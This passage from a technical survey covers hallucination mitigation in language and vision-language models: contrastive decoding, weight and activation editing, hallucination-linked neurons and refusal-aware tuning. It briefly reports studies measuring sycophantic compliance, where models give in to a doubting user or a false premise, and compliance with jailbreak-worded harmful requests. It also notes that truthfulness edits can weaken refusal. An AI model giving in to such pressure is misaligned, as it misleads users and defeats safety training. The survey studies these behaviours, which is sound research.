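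| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Yes answers | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random | Ordinary | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| COCO random | VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| COCO random | Noisy image only | 76.7 | 28.2 | 54.9 | 1.5 |
| GQA adversarial | Ordinary | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| GQA adversarial | VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |
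| GQA adversarial | Noisy image only | 71.5 | 41.3 | 62.8 | 19.8 |

On the COCO questions, VCD raised accuracy by 1.5 points but also made LLaVA confirm almost four times as many absent objects. Accuracy rose because LLaVA had answered yes too rarely, and more of the extra yes answers were correct than wrong. On the GQA questions, LLaVA already answered yes slightly too often, and VCD lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

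The noisy images explain the shift. They made LLaVA answer "no" more often than the real images did, and it confirmed slightly fewer absent objects. Subtracting scores that lean towards "no" pushes every answer towards "yes". VCD was designed in the expectation that noisy images would provoke hallucinations, which the subtraction would cancel.

Yin and colleagues then built two sham methods that raise the share of yes answers without using the image any better. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. On the COCO random questions, the first raised LLaVA's accuracy to 87.6 per cent and the second raised it to 89.6 per cent, higher than with VCD. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, both methods beat VCD.

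The gain on POPE is therefore not evidence that VCD ties the model's answers more closely to the image. These results do not show a loss of reasoning either, because POPE only tests whether the model can tell if an object is present.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether VCD's adjustment to LLaVA's answers depended on whether the model was hallucinating. They took the POPE questions that LLaVA answered with yes and compared the correct answers with the hallucinated ones. VCD pushed 96.5 per cent of the hallucinated answers further towards yes, on average by almost as much as it pushed the correct ones. From the eighth layer onwards, a simple classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the object was present, but VCD's subtraction made almost no use of that information.

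Bendre and colleagues also replaced the subtraction with a single constant for all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave 86.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.5 for ordinary greedy decoding, and outperformed all three contrastive methods they tested.

### The cut-off rule and greedy decoding

Many papers compare contrastive decoding with random sampling, which makes the cut-off rule appear to cure hallucination. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA is asked about a mobile phone that is not in the picture. It gives "no" a probability of 91.2 per cent and "yes" 8.8 per cent, so sampling gives the wrong answer about one time in eleven. With β = 0.1, the rule discards "yes" because it is just under a tenth as likely as "no", and the model always answers correctly. Greedy decoding would have given the same answer without a noisy image or a cut-off.

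On the GQA version of POPE, the rule alone raised the accuracy of sampled answers by 1.2 to 1.6 points. This was nearly all of VCD's gain on the popular and adversarial questions, and just over half of it on the random ones.

Bendre and colleagues found a similar pattern in captions of 500 COCO photographs. SID (self-introspective decoding) is a contrastive method that weakens the model by keeping only the image patches that receive the least attention. The table gives the percentage of object mentions that were invented.

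| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 17.3 | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| VCD | 17.4 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| SID | 15.0 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Sampling with the cut-off rule only | 16.3 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Greedy | 13.9 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

Greedy decoding was best for all three models. When the researchers replaced VCD's adjustment on LLaVA with random noise of similar size and kept the cut-off rule, the hallucination rate fell from 17.4 to 14.1 per cent, so VCD's subtraction was no better than noise for captions on this model.

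In Yu and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, VCD raised the share of invented objects from 13.3 to 15.8 per cent and lowered coverage from 80.6 to 77.4 per cent, so fuller captions do not explain the poor results either.

### Contrastive methods that favour the right object

The case against VCD doesn't necessarily apply to every contrastive method. Chen, Li and colleagues tested four of them in a way that avoids both the yes-or-no bias and the cut-off rule. They wrote a question about each of 2,000 COCO photographs, offering one object that was present and four that were not, and compared the options' scores before any filtering. ICD, or instruction contrastive decoding, weakens the model with a misleading instruction, while AvisC weakens it by altering its internal representation of the image. The results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 71.1 per cent without any of these methods.

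| Method | Questions where it favoured the correct object (%) | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6 | 62 | 100 | 69.2 |
| ICD | 93.6 | 135 | 8 | 77.5 |
| SID | 74.7 | 288 | 81 | 81.5 |
| AvisC | 98.3 | 255 | 15 | 83.1 |

VCD helped the wrong objects more often than the right one. The other three methods mostly helped the right one, although SID also introduced many errors. Tripling the strength α magnified these differences. Accuracy rose to 83.2 per cent for ICD and 87.2 for AvisC, but fell to 77.2 for SID and 63.3 for VCD.

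AvisC also did better on POPE without relying on extra yes answers. With AvisC, the share of present objects that LLaVA confirmed rose from 74.4 to 76.0 per cent, and the share of absent objects it wrongly confirmed fell from 8.1 to 7.0 per cent, while VCD raised both shares.

The two studies partly disagree about SID. Bendre and colleagues count it as a failure on POPE because it pushed hallucinated answers towards yes. But it pushed correct answers almost twice as far, by 3.1 units of log-odds compared with 1.6. With a stricter threshold for answering yes, that difference might help separate present objects from absent ones. Alternatively, SID might just exaggerate confidence the model already had, without adding new information.

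How well a method works also depends on the model. ICD helped LLaVA, but it cut the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, from 21.8 to 12.8 per cent. On InstructBLIP, ICD favoured the correct object in only 5.6 per cent of questions.

Success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to captions, where the method alters every word and each change affects the words after it. Chen, Li and colleagues found that all five contrastive methods they tried made captions more descriptive. In a separate test, they gave the model either a plain opening or a more descriptive one with the same objects. The descriptive opening raised the share of continuations containing an invented object from 20.0 to 31.7 per cent at the same length. A method could therefore choose objects better and still produce more captions with errors.

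### Effects on general ability and reasoning

Yu and colleagues provide the widest set of general benchmarks for VCD.

| Model | Decoding | MMBench | TextVQA | MM-Vet | MME, cognition part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Ordinary | 62.8 | 54.2 | 31.1 | 335 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VCD | 54.2 | 45.7 | 30.2 | 290 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary | 83.5 | 77.9 | 67.5 | 624 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VCD | 81.5 | 76.0 | 65.7 | 611 |
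| Qwen3-VL-4B | Ordinary | 84.1 | 78.1 | 68.0 | 610 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | VCD | 83.9 | 77.1 | 8.6 | 607 |

VCD lowered every score in the table, but mostly by much less on the two newer models. The exception is Qwen3-VL's collapse on MM-Vet, which is more likely to come from a fault in how VCD and the model worked together on that test, or in how the judge read the answers, than from a real loss of ability. A loss that large should have lowered its scores sharply elsewhere too, but on LLaVA-Bench, which also has open questions marked by an AI judge, its score fell only from 95.6 to 88.0.

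Yin and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the cognition part of MME fell from 350 to 295 with VCD and to 304 with SID. Those questions test reasoning only lightly.

*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on MMMU, a harder benchmark of university-level questions with images. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 33.7 per cent correctly with ordinary sampling. This fell to 26.9 per cent with VCD, 30.3 with ICD and 30.4 with SID. It stayed at 33.7 with OPERA, which penalises over-reliance on a few earlier tokens instead of subtracting scores.

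The drop with VCD is about 61 questions out of 900, too many to attribute to chance. It was largest in the humanities and social sciences, where accuracy fell from 45.8 to 23.3 per cent, and in art and design, where it fell from 49.2 to 29.2. Many of these questions require background knowledge as well as the image. The model still has that knowledge when the image is only noise, so VCD may be subtracting it, as with "chair" in the worked example. But LLaVA was not far above guessing even without VCD, and MMMU scores don't separate lost knowledge from lost reasoning or from a shift towards certain answer letters.

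Zhao and colleagues' own method, SAFE, runs the model with and without the image and penalises words whose probability doesn't depend on it. SAFE scored 34.1 per cent overall on MMMU, but accuracy on science questions fell from 32.0 to 23.3 per cent. On MMHal-Bench, 44 per cent of SAFE's answers contained hallucinations, compared with 76 per cent for beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once. Zhao and colleagues caution that the test is small and that its single AI judge may favour SAFE's more conservative answers. In captions, SAFE lowered the share of invented objects from 16.2 to 14.8 per cent, but it also mentioned fewer of the real objects, with coverage falling from 76.4 to 74.6 per cent.

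Studies in this area rarely test reasoning. Of those by Yin et al., Bendre et al., Yu et al. and Zhao et al., only the last includes MMMU, and none includes MathVista, a set of math problems with images.

Contrastive decoding need not harm reasoning. *Thinking by Subtraction* applies it only at tokens where the model is uncertain, and reports that results on text reasoning tasks stayed the same or improved. For images, *Spotlight and Shadow* (2026) takes the contrast from the model's intermediate layers in a single run, and reports fewer hallucinations and better general multimodal reasoning.

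### Contrast and revision in text

In text, the weakened version can be the same model without a supplied document. Context-aware decoding subtracts the scores the model gives without the document from those it gives with it, which favours words that the document supports. Huang points out that if the document contains a wrong date, that date may gain the most. The answer would then be more faithful to the document but less accurate.

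DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) subtracts an earlier layer's predictions from those of the final layer. It is based on the assumption that factual knowledge appears mainly in the later layers. Huang reports its results for LLaMA-33B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 31.7 to 49.1 per cent. But the share that were true fell from 62.5 to 56.4 per cent, while the share that were informative rose from 69.0 to 92.4 per cent. TruthfulQA counts a non-committal reply as true but uninformative, so DoLa's main effect here was to make the model give definite answers more often. The model gave more correct information but also more falsehoods, whereas a model that learns to withhold answers gives less of both.

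Other training-free methods revise a finished draft, which can discard correct content. Huang describes a comparison of two editing systems given the same drafts and evidence. One improved support from sources by 12.9 points but kept the draft's original meaning in only 16 per cent of cases. The other improved support by 8.0 points and kept the meaning in 90 per cent.

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, looked for a different cost. They compared three methods:

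- DoLa.
- Chain of verification (CoVe), in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft.
- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds relevant documents to the prompt.

The study measured two kinds of creativity: convergent thinking, which is solving a problem correctly within its constraints, and divergent thinking, which is producing varied or unusual ideas. The NeoCoder test has 199 programming problems that forbid more and more of the usual techniques. Its convergent score is the share of programs that work and obey the constraints, and its divergent score is the share of techniques that do not appear in a set of human solutions. The CS4 test asks for stories that satisfy up to 39 constraints. Its convergent score combines a story's coherence with the constraints it meets, and its divergent score measures variety in word sequences.

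The researchers tested Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Qwen-Coder 7B on the programming problems. They tested only the two smaller Llamas and Mistral on the stories. The table shows how much each model's divergent score changed relative to its ordinary score.

| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Up to 12.5% higher for Llama 1B, 2–4% higher for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder, mixed for Mistral | 5–8% higher for the Llamas, about 2% higher for Mistral |
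| DoLa | Mostly 0.5–2.5% lower | About 8% lower for Llama 1B, 2–3% lower for the others |
| RAG | From about 5% lower to 3% higher, with no clear pattern | Not tested |

None of the methods changed convergent scores much. The programming score requires working code, so this is some evidence that the methods did not weaken the models' ability to solve problems.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that DoLa reduces variety because it subtracts early layers that contribute to variety. Activations in those layers predicted unusual answers better than activations in later layers did. When the researchers strengthened the layers most linked to creativity and weakened those least linked to it, divergent scores rose and convergent scores did not fall.

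The divergent scores measure creativity only roughly, since a program can score high without working and a story can score high through odd wording. Most of the changes are also small. The study measured creativity but not hallucination, so it can't show whether DoLa lost variety in exchange for more accurate answers or whether CoVe's gain came with fewer errors.

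## Removing hallucination-linked directions and neurons inside the model

Representation editing changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. It acts earlier than contrastive decoding, which adjusts word scores after the model calculates them. Some methods steer the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it runs. Others change the weights once so that the model can no longer use a chosen direction in its activations, and others weaken individual neurons. An edit can avoid an alignment tax only if useful abilities don't need what it removes.

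### Finding a direction and projecting it out

*Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) edits the weights of vision-language models. It starts with pairs of descriptions of the same picture, one accurate and one in which GPT-3.5 has replaced real objects with plausible invented ones. The model processes the picture with each description, and the method averages the model's activations at a given layer over all the tokens. It then subtracts the average for the accurate description from the average for the false one, which cancels out much of what the two have in common, such as the picture itself.

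With N pairs and D numbers in each activation, the differences form a table E with N rows and D columns. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the directions in which these differences are largest:

$$E = U\,\Sigma\,V^{\top}$$

The columns of V are the directions, in order of importance. Nullu takes the first k of them, V_k, and uses them to edit the weights W of the layer's feed-forward block, the part that holds most of its neurons:

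$$W_{\text{new}} = (I - V_k V_k^{\top})\,W$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The expression in brackets removes the part of an activation that lies along the chosen directions. Yang and colleagues make this edit once in each of several layers, and the edited model needs no extra computation when it runs.

To find out what Nullu deletes, Yang and colleagues translated the directions back into words from the model's vocabulary. The clearest results included common caption words such as "background" and "middle", which overlapped with the words that LLaVA-1.5 favours when the image is distorted. They conclude that Nullu, like VCD, weakens tendencies that come from the language model rather than the image. That would explain why it reduces hallucination, but the same tendencies also help a model form sentences and make sensible inferences.

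Nullu also resembles preference optimisation. In a simplified model, Yang and colleagues show that part of each DPO update counteracts the difference between the activations for the preferred and rejected answers. Nullu is designed to remove that difference in one step, without training.

### How shared features cause damage

A small example shows how deleting a direction can harm something else. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, and that the model represents a useful feature, such as the number of people in a picture, as (1, 0). Suppose also that the contrast between true and false descriptions gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. The useful feature overlaps with this direction by 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so deleting the direction gives

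$$(1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

The squared length of the result is 0.64² + 0.48² = 0.64, so the feature has lost 36 per cent of its squared length. Its direction has also changed, so later layers may process it incorrectly. If the deleted direction had been (0, 1), the useful feature would have stayed intact.

In general, deleting a direction removes a share of a feature's squared length equal to the squared cosine of the angle between them. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so deleting a random direction would do little harm to any one feature. But a direction taken from differences between captions is more likely to overlap with features the model uses to write captions.

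VTI, a steering method for vision-language models that adds fixed vectors to the activations in every layer, may be a case of this. In tests reported in *Revis* (2026), it reduced the share of short captions with an invented object from 14 to 9 per cent, but it also lowered the model's MM-Vet score from 70.2 to 56.4. In Long and colleagues' comparison, VTI's caption score on AMBER fell to 47.7.

*Revis* attributes the loss of general ability to steering vectors that mix hallucination with general language knowledge. Its own method strengthens visual information instead of suppressing errors. Steering with the raw visual vector led to the same trade-off, but once the researchers removed the part that overlapped with language knowledge, the vector reduced hallucination and preserved general ability. This is better evidence for shared features than the VTI result, because the two vectors come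 from the same method and differ mainly in that overlap. MM-Vet tests more than reasoning, so VTI's 14-point drop could also come from badly written answers.

### Steering text models

Steering can also lower reasoning scores in text-only models. ITI (inference-time intervention) pushes the outputs of selected attention heads in a direction linked to true answers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens. TruthX learns its direction with a separate network. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) tested both methods on common-sense and mathematical questions and found that they sometimes lowered the model's accuracy.

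The paper suggests that a direction measured in advance may stop fitting after a few steps, because a model's activations change as it works through a problem. The direction could then do harm even if it shared no features with useful abilities at the start. The paper's own method, USteer, steers according to the model's uncertainty and improved accuracy, but it needed careful tuning. The best strength for Llama-3.2-1B was 0.3 on GSM8K and 0.03 on AQuA, although both test mathematical word problems.

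*HACK* (2025) separates hallucinations about facts the model knows from hallucinations about facts it doesn't know. Steering corrected errors of the first kind but not the second, as expected, since steering can't supply a missing fact. It also made some correct answers wrong, but at most 7 per cent of them. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, a 7 per cent loss adds about four errors, so steering must correct more than four existing errors to improve accuracy overall. Steering the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, gave much worse results.

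Steering strength also matters. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which moderate steering lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by only a couple of points, while strong steering made open-ended text noticeably worse. The effect also varies widely between prompts, and for some it is the opposite of what was intended.

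Training can make steering more selective. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) trains a model to behave as if it were being steered. The trained model hallucinated about as little as an ordinarily steered model on questions whose answers it didn't know, but did better on questions it could answer. The paper reports no loss of general ability on MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA or MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. GSM8K and GPQA both require reasoning, so these results are evidence that a method based on directions can preserve reasoning ability.

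*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil et al., 2025) found that editing a model to make it more truthful can also weaken its refusal of harmful requests, because the two behaviours share components.

### An attempt to separate hallucination from useful content

Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, found that models edited with methods such as Nullu repeated themselves and wrote incoherent text more often than the originals. They also found that Nullu noticeably shifted the activations for 1,000 accurate prompts. They blame the subtraction of one set of activations from another, which leaves some ordinary meaning mixed in with the hallucination, and the edit itself, which changes every weight in the chosen block, including those that have little to do with hallucination.

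Their method, MPD, has a stage for each fault. The first stage finds the main directions in the activations for accurate descriptions and treats them as useful. P is the matrix that keeps only the part of an activation lying along those directions. For an activation h from a false description, the hallucinatory part is whatever remains:

$$\tilde h = (I - P)\,h$$

The formula as printed multiplies the activation matrix from the wrong side, which would mix examples instead of features. The version here follows the written explanation.

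The second stage chooses which weights to edit. Each neuron has a weight vector w, and MPD measures how closely it points in the same direction as the hallucinatory parts, using the average cosine similarity. It edits only the closest 6,000 vectors in each chosen layer. If the rows of the table H are the hallucinatory parts, the edit is

$$w_{\text{new}} = Q\,w, \qquad Q = I - H^{\top}(H H^{\top})^{-1} H$$

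The matrix Q removes any component along the rows of H, so it serves the same purpose as the bracketed term in Nullu's formula.

In the two-number example, MPD would first remove the useful direction (1, 0) from (0.6, 0.8), leaving (0, 0.8). Deleting the direction of this remainder, (0, 1), does not harm the useful feature. But if the model represents a hallucination as (0.6, 0.8), this edit would leave (0.6, 0), which has 36 per cent of the original squared length. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, MPD estimates the separable part of hallucination more accurately than plain subtraction. Their proof does not provide a way to remove the part that overlaps with useful content. Where the overlap is real, an editor has to leave some hallucination in place or damage some useful content.

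They tested MPD on three models from 2023. The table gives results for each model without editing, with Nullu, and with MPD. MMHal-Bench scores range from 0 to 6.

| Model | Version | Captions with an invented object (%) | Coverage on AMBER (%) | Hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench (%) | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Original | 32.4 | 65.2 | 71 | 1.61 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Nullu | 21.4 | 57.7 | 77 | 1.32 |
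| MiniGPT-4 | MPD | 19.4 | 63.2 | 79 | 1.69 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Original | 22.9 | 53.5 | 65 | 2.00 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Nullu | 15.6 | 53.2 | 61 | 2.19 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | MPD | 14.0 | 53.4 | 59 | 2.23 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | 20.4 | 50.5 | 60 | 2.26 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Nullu | 15.2 | 49.0 | 71 | 1.61 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MPD | 12.8 | 51.2 | 58 | 1.57 |

In a test with captions of at most 64 tokens, MPD cut the share with an invented object by 37 to 40 per cent. On AMBER, it cut the share of captions with a hallucination from 69.2 to 45.7 per cent for MiniGPT-4, but only from 26.4 to 25.1 per cent for LLaVA. Coverage on AMBER stayed within two points of the original model's.

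The MMHal-Bench results are less favourable. MiniGPT-4 gave more hallucinated answers after the edit. LLaVA gave about as many as before, but its score fell from 2.26 to 1.57. The judge gives at least 3 to any answer without a hallucination, and more if it is informative. With 42 per cent of LLaVA's answers free of hallucination, its score could not have been lower than about 1.26. A score of 1.57 would therefore mean that most answers contained little information, which would be the kind of loss of helpfulness MPD is meant to prevent. The 1.57 may also be a misprint, since Zhu and colleagues describe it as the best score for LLaVA, but it is the lowest in their table.

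### How much ability the edit preserved

Zhu and colleagues report that their method reduced hallucination by 23.4 per cent and kept 97.4 per cent of general ability, as measured on LLaVA-Bench and MME. They don't explain how they calculated either figure. All three models scored higher on LLaVA-Bench, which doesn't fit a loss of 2.6 per cent. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, went from 5.59 to 6.39 out of 10 for accuracy and from 4.72 to 5.52 for detail.

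The 97.4 per cent does match the change in LLaVA's BLEU score, which fell from 15.72 to 15.31, or 97.4 per cent of the original. BLEU measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with reference captions, so if the figure comes from this score, it is a poor measure of general ability.

The main tests require little reasoning. Zhu and colleagues used only MME's four perception tasks on the existence, number, position and colour of objects. LLaVA-Bench is small, and only some of its questions call for reasoning.

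Zhu and colleagues also ran two harder tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B alone. Its score rose from 35.7 to 36.5 per cent on MMMU and from 10.1 to 11.0 per cent on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. These results show no sign of harm, but LLaVA had little reasoning ability to lose, and they did not repeat the tests on a newer model. On HallusionBench, which tests illusions and other errors beyond invented objects, the results for the edited versions of mPLUG-Owl2 are identical to those for MiniGPT-4. This looks like a copying error, so these results can't show whether the edits do harm.

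The experiments also don't show which of the two stages protects the model. The MME score rose from 613 to 629 as the number of edited vectors per layer increased from 1,000 to 5,000, then stayed about level. If editing too many weights were the main problem, the score should have fallen as the edit grew. It didn't within the range tested, so shared features are the more likely cause of the damage that Nullu did.

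### Suppressing text only where it conflicts with the image

A more selective edit could keep the language model's knowledge and weaken it only when it contradicts the picture. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, do this inside the attention heads. Each head gathers information from both the image tokens and the text tokens, and its output is exactly the sum of the two contributions. Their method multiplies the text contribution by a number g between 0 and 1:

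$$O = O_{\text{image}} + g\,O_{\text{text}}$$

For each new token, the software estimates whether the image and text contributions each make that token more or less likely. If both have the same effect, g stays at 1. If the text makes the token more likely and the image makes it less likely, g falls below 0.5 in the heads that depend most on text. In the reverse case, the suppression is milder. In VCD's "chair" example, the image and the text both make the correct word more likely, so this method would not suppress the heads involved.

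On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of long captions with an invented object fell from 52.8 to 34.2 per cent. Coverage went from 77.3 to 77.8 per cent and the captions became slightly longer, so the drop did not come from saying less. The total MME score rose from 1,640 to 1,897, with improvements in common-sense reasoning and numerical calculation. Those parts of MME are easy, and Cheng and colleagues' main tests don't include a harder one such as MMMU. The method also takes 2.3 times as long per token as ordinary decoding.

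In the same test, VTI cut the rate to 37.6 per cent and raised coverage to 79.3. VTI can therefore look harmless on one model's captions despite the large loss on MM-Vet that *Revis* reports, so coverage alone does not rule out damage. Cheng and colleagues warn that their own method may make answers more conservative and less descriptive when the image is unclear or the task calls for background knowledge.

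### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for individual neurons linked to hallucination in six text models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, repeating each question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting ignorance. This excluded questions that the model answered inconsistently. They then used GPT-4o to mark the words that contained the answer, such as a name or a date.

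For each neuron j, they measured how much of its layer's output came from that neuron while the model wrote the answer:

$$c_j = \frac{\lVert h_j \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here h is the output of the feed-forward block and h_j is the part that neuron j contributes. They trained a simple classifier to recognise hallucinated answers from these numbers. It gives each neuron a weight θ_j, and the training minimises

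$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

The second term penalises every non-zero weight, so the classifier assigns a weight of zero to nearly all the neurons. Gao and colleagues call those with a positive weight H-neurons. Their share ranges from about 1 to 35 in every 100,000 neurons.

On new TriviaQA questions, classifiers using these neurons identified hallucinated answers with 70 to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for the same number of random neurons. The classifiers usually also worked on questions about things that don't exist, except in Llama-3.1-8B, where their accuracy was 43 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for random neurons.

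Gao and colleagues chose λ by looking for a set of neurons that predicted hallucination well and could be switched off without harming the model's performance on TriviaQA. This criterion gives some protection to factual recall, but not to mathematics, coding or translation.

### What scaling the neurons changed

To test what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by a factor α as the model ran. Setting α to 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them alone, and 3 triples their activity. The researchers then measured how often each model complied with four kinds of pressure:

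- Questions with a false premise, such as one that assumes cats have feathers.
- Made-up information in a supplied passage.
- A user who doubts a correct answer and asks whether the model is sure.
- Harmful requests worded to get round safety training.

Compliance generally rose with α on all four. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit of α in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If the same slopes hold below α = 1, switching the neurons off would lower compliance by two or three points. The trend was uneven. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the tendency to give in to a doubtful user first rose and then fell as α increased.

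Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote over-compliance, a general tendency to give users what they seem to want. On this view, a model invents an answer for much the same reason it accepts a false premise. The neurons also predict hallucination in models that have only been pre-trained, and instruction training changes them less than it changes most other neurons.

If that is right, turning the neurons down could easily make a model less useful, because users want a summary to follow the supplied text, even though doing so is a fault when the text is false. The test with made-up passages counts an answer that agrees with the passage as compliance, although the benchmark scores that answer as correct. A model that complies less on this test might therefore also work less well with documents.

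Gao and colleagues warn that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control, and that researchers still need a way to reduce hallucination while keeping the model helpful. They also used random neurons as a control only when checking the classifier, not in the scaling experiments, so part of the scaling effect could come from disturbing the model, regardless of which neurons are scaled.

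### Follow-up tests with random neurons

Three studies included that control and measured factual errors instead of compliance. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) scaled the neurons in three models and tested them on 200 questions in each of six subjects, from general knowledge to computer code. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) switched them off in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) edited three medical models and one general model and tested them on four sets of medical questions.

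The table compares the effect of the selected neurons with that of random ones. All figures are in percentage points. The last row gives the absolute change in the models' output.

| Models and questions | Measure | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, six subjects | Change in hallucination rate | +0.2 | About 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, general knowledge | Change in accuracy | −2.4 | −1.4 |
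| MedGemma 4B, biomedical questions | Change in accuracy | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| Four models, medical questions | Size of change in output | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Vaddi and Vaddi found that switching the neurons off had essentially no effect, raising the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316). Tripling the neurons' activity changed the rate by even less. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including wrong choices in classification tasks, so they might have missed an effect that applies only to invented facts.

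When Cavus and colleagues switched off the hallucination-linked neurons in Gemma, its accuracy fell from 0.496 to 0.472. It should have risen if the neurons caused false answers. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, to 0.490.

Cavus and colleagues take the fall in accuracy as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role beyond that of random ones. Their random control weakens this interpretation, because switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy to 0.482, a drop more than half as large. Their significance test compares the edited model with the original, so it doesn't establish that the remaining one-point difference between the targeted and random edits is real. Their automatic judge also marks refusals as wrong, so if the edit made Gemma decline more often, some of the fall would reflect withheld answers rather than lost knowledge. They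 did not test general ability, and name this as the most important next step.

In the medical study, Vankadaru and colleagues report that a simple classifier could detect the signal well, with AUROC scores between 0.77 and 0.86. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But when they changed the neurons, the output moved by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096, which includes zero. None of the 16 combinations of model and question set showed a significant advantage over the controls, and stronger changes did not make answers more accurate. Some combinations had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, too few to detect a modest effect, but the larger sets showed no advantage either.

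### Why a readable signal may not control the answer

One reason is that many neurons carry the same information. Vankadaru and colleagues found that 500 neurons picked at random from a single layer detected hallucination almost as well as their best classifier, with an AUROC of 0.807 compared with 0.808 in one model. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons they had selected in Gemma were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier did not use. A classifier trained with a penalty for using many neurons tends to pick one from a group of near-duplicates more or less arbitrarily, so switching that neuron off leaves the others working.

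The signal also depends on the subject. When Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers on one subject and tested them on others, the average AUROC fell from 0.783 on the training subject to 0.563 on the others. In one model, a classifier trained on computer code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so activity linked to errors in code went with correct answers about morals. Suppressing those neurons in every subject could plausibly help in one and do harm in another. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer, with scores of 0.63 to 0.87, but only between three sets of factual questions.

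A neuron's activity may also predict an error without causing it. For instance, the neuron might respond to unfamiliar names, and the model is likely to answer wrongly about people it has learned little about. Switching the neuron off would not supply the missing fact, just as steering in *HACK* did not correct errors about facts the model hadn't learned.

Gao and colleagues' results may differ from the later ones because the teams measured different things. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons could affect how readily a model goes along with a user but have little effect on whether its answers are true. The later studies also don't rule out other kinds of edit. Vankadaru and colleagues changed one layer at a time and allowed only short answers, so editing several layers at once might still give some control.

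## Teaching language models to say "I don't know"

If a developer can't correct a model's false answers, the next best option may be to train the model to withhold them. In the usual method, refusal-aware tuning, the developer first asks the model every question in a training set and marks its answers. The developer keeps the correct answer in the training data for each question the model got right, and replaces it with "I don't know" for each one it got wrong. The model is then fine-tuned on this data so that it learns to decline new questions it would get wrong.

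The same method works with images. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) first fine-tunes a vision-language model to give a standard refusal, then uses DPO to make honest refusals more likely than hallucinated answers.

An early study, *Defining Boundaries* (Zhang, Xu and Cai, 2024), found that this kind of training could make a model less helpful even when it rarely refused. The study looked at tasks that a text-only model cannot do, such as dusting a bookshelf. The researchers took the infeasible instructions in a training set, about 7.5 per cent of the total, and replaced their answers with refusals. LLaMA-2-7B then refused 73.5 per cent of infeasible tasks, compared with 13.0 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. For the smaller OpenLLaMA-3B, the refusal rate rose from 10.5 to 66 per cent.

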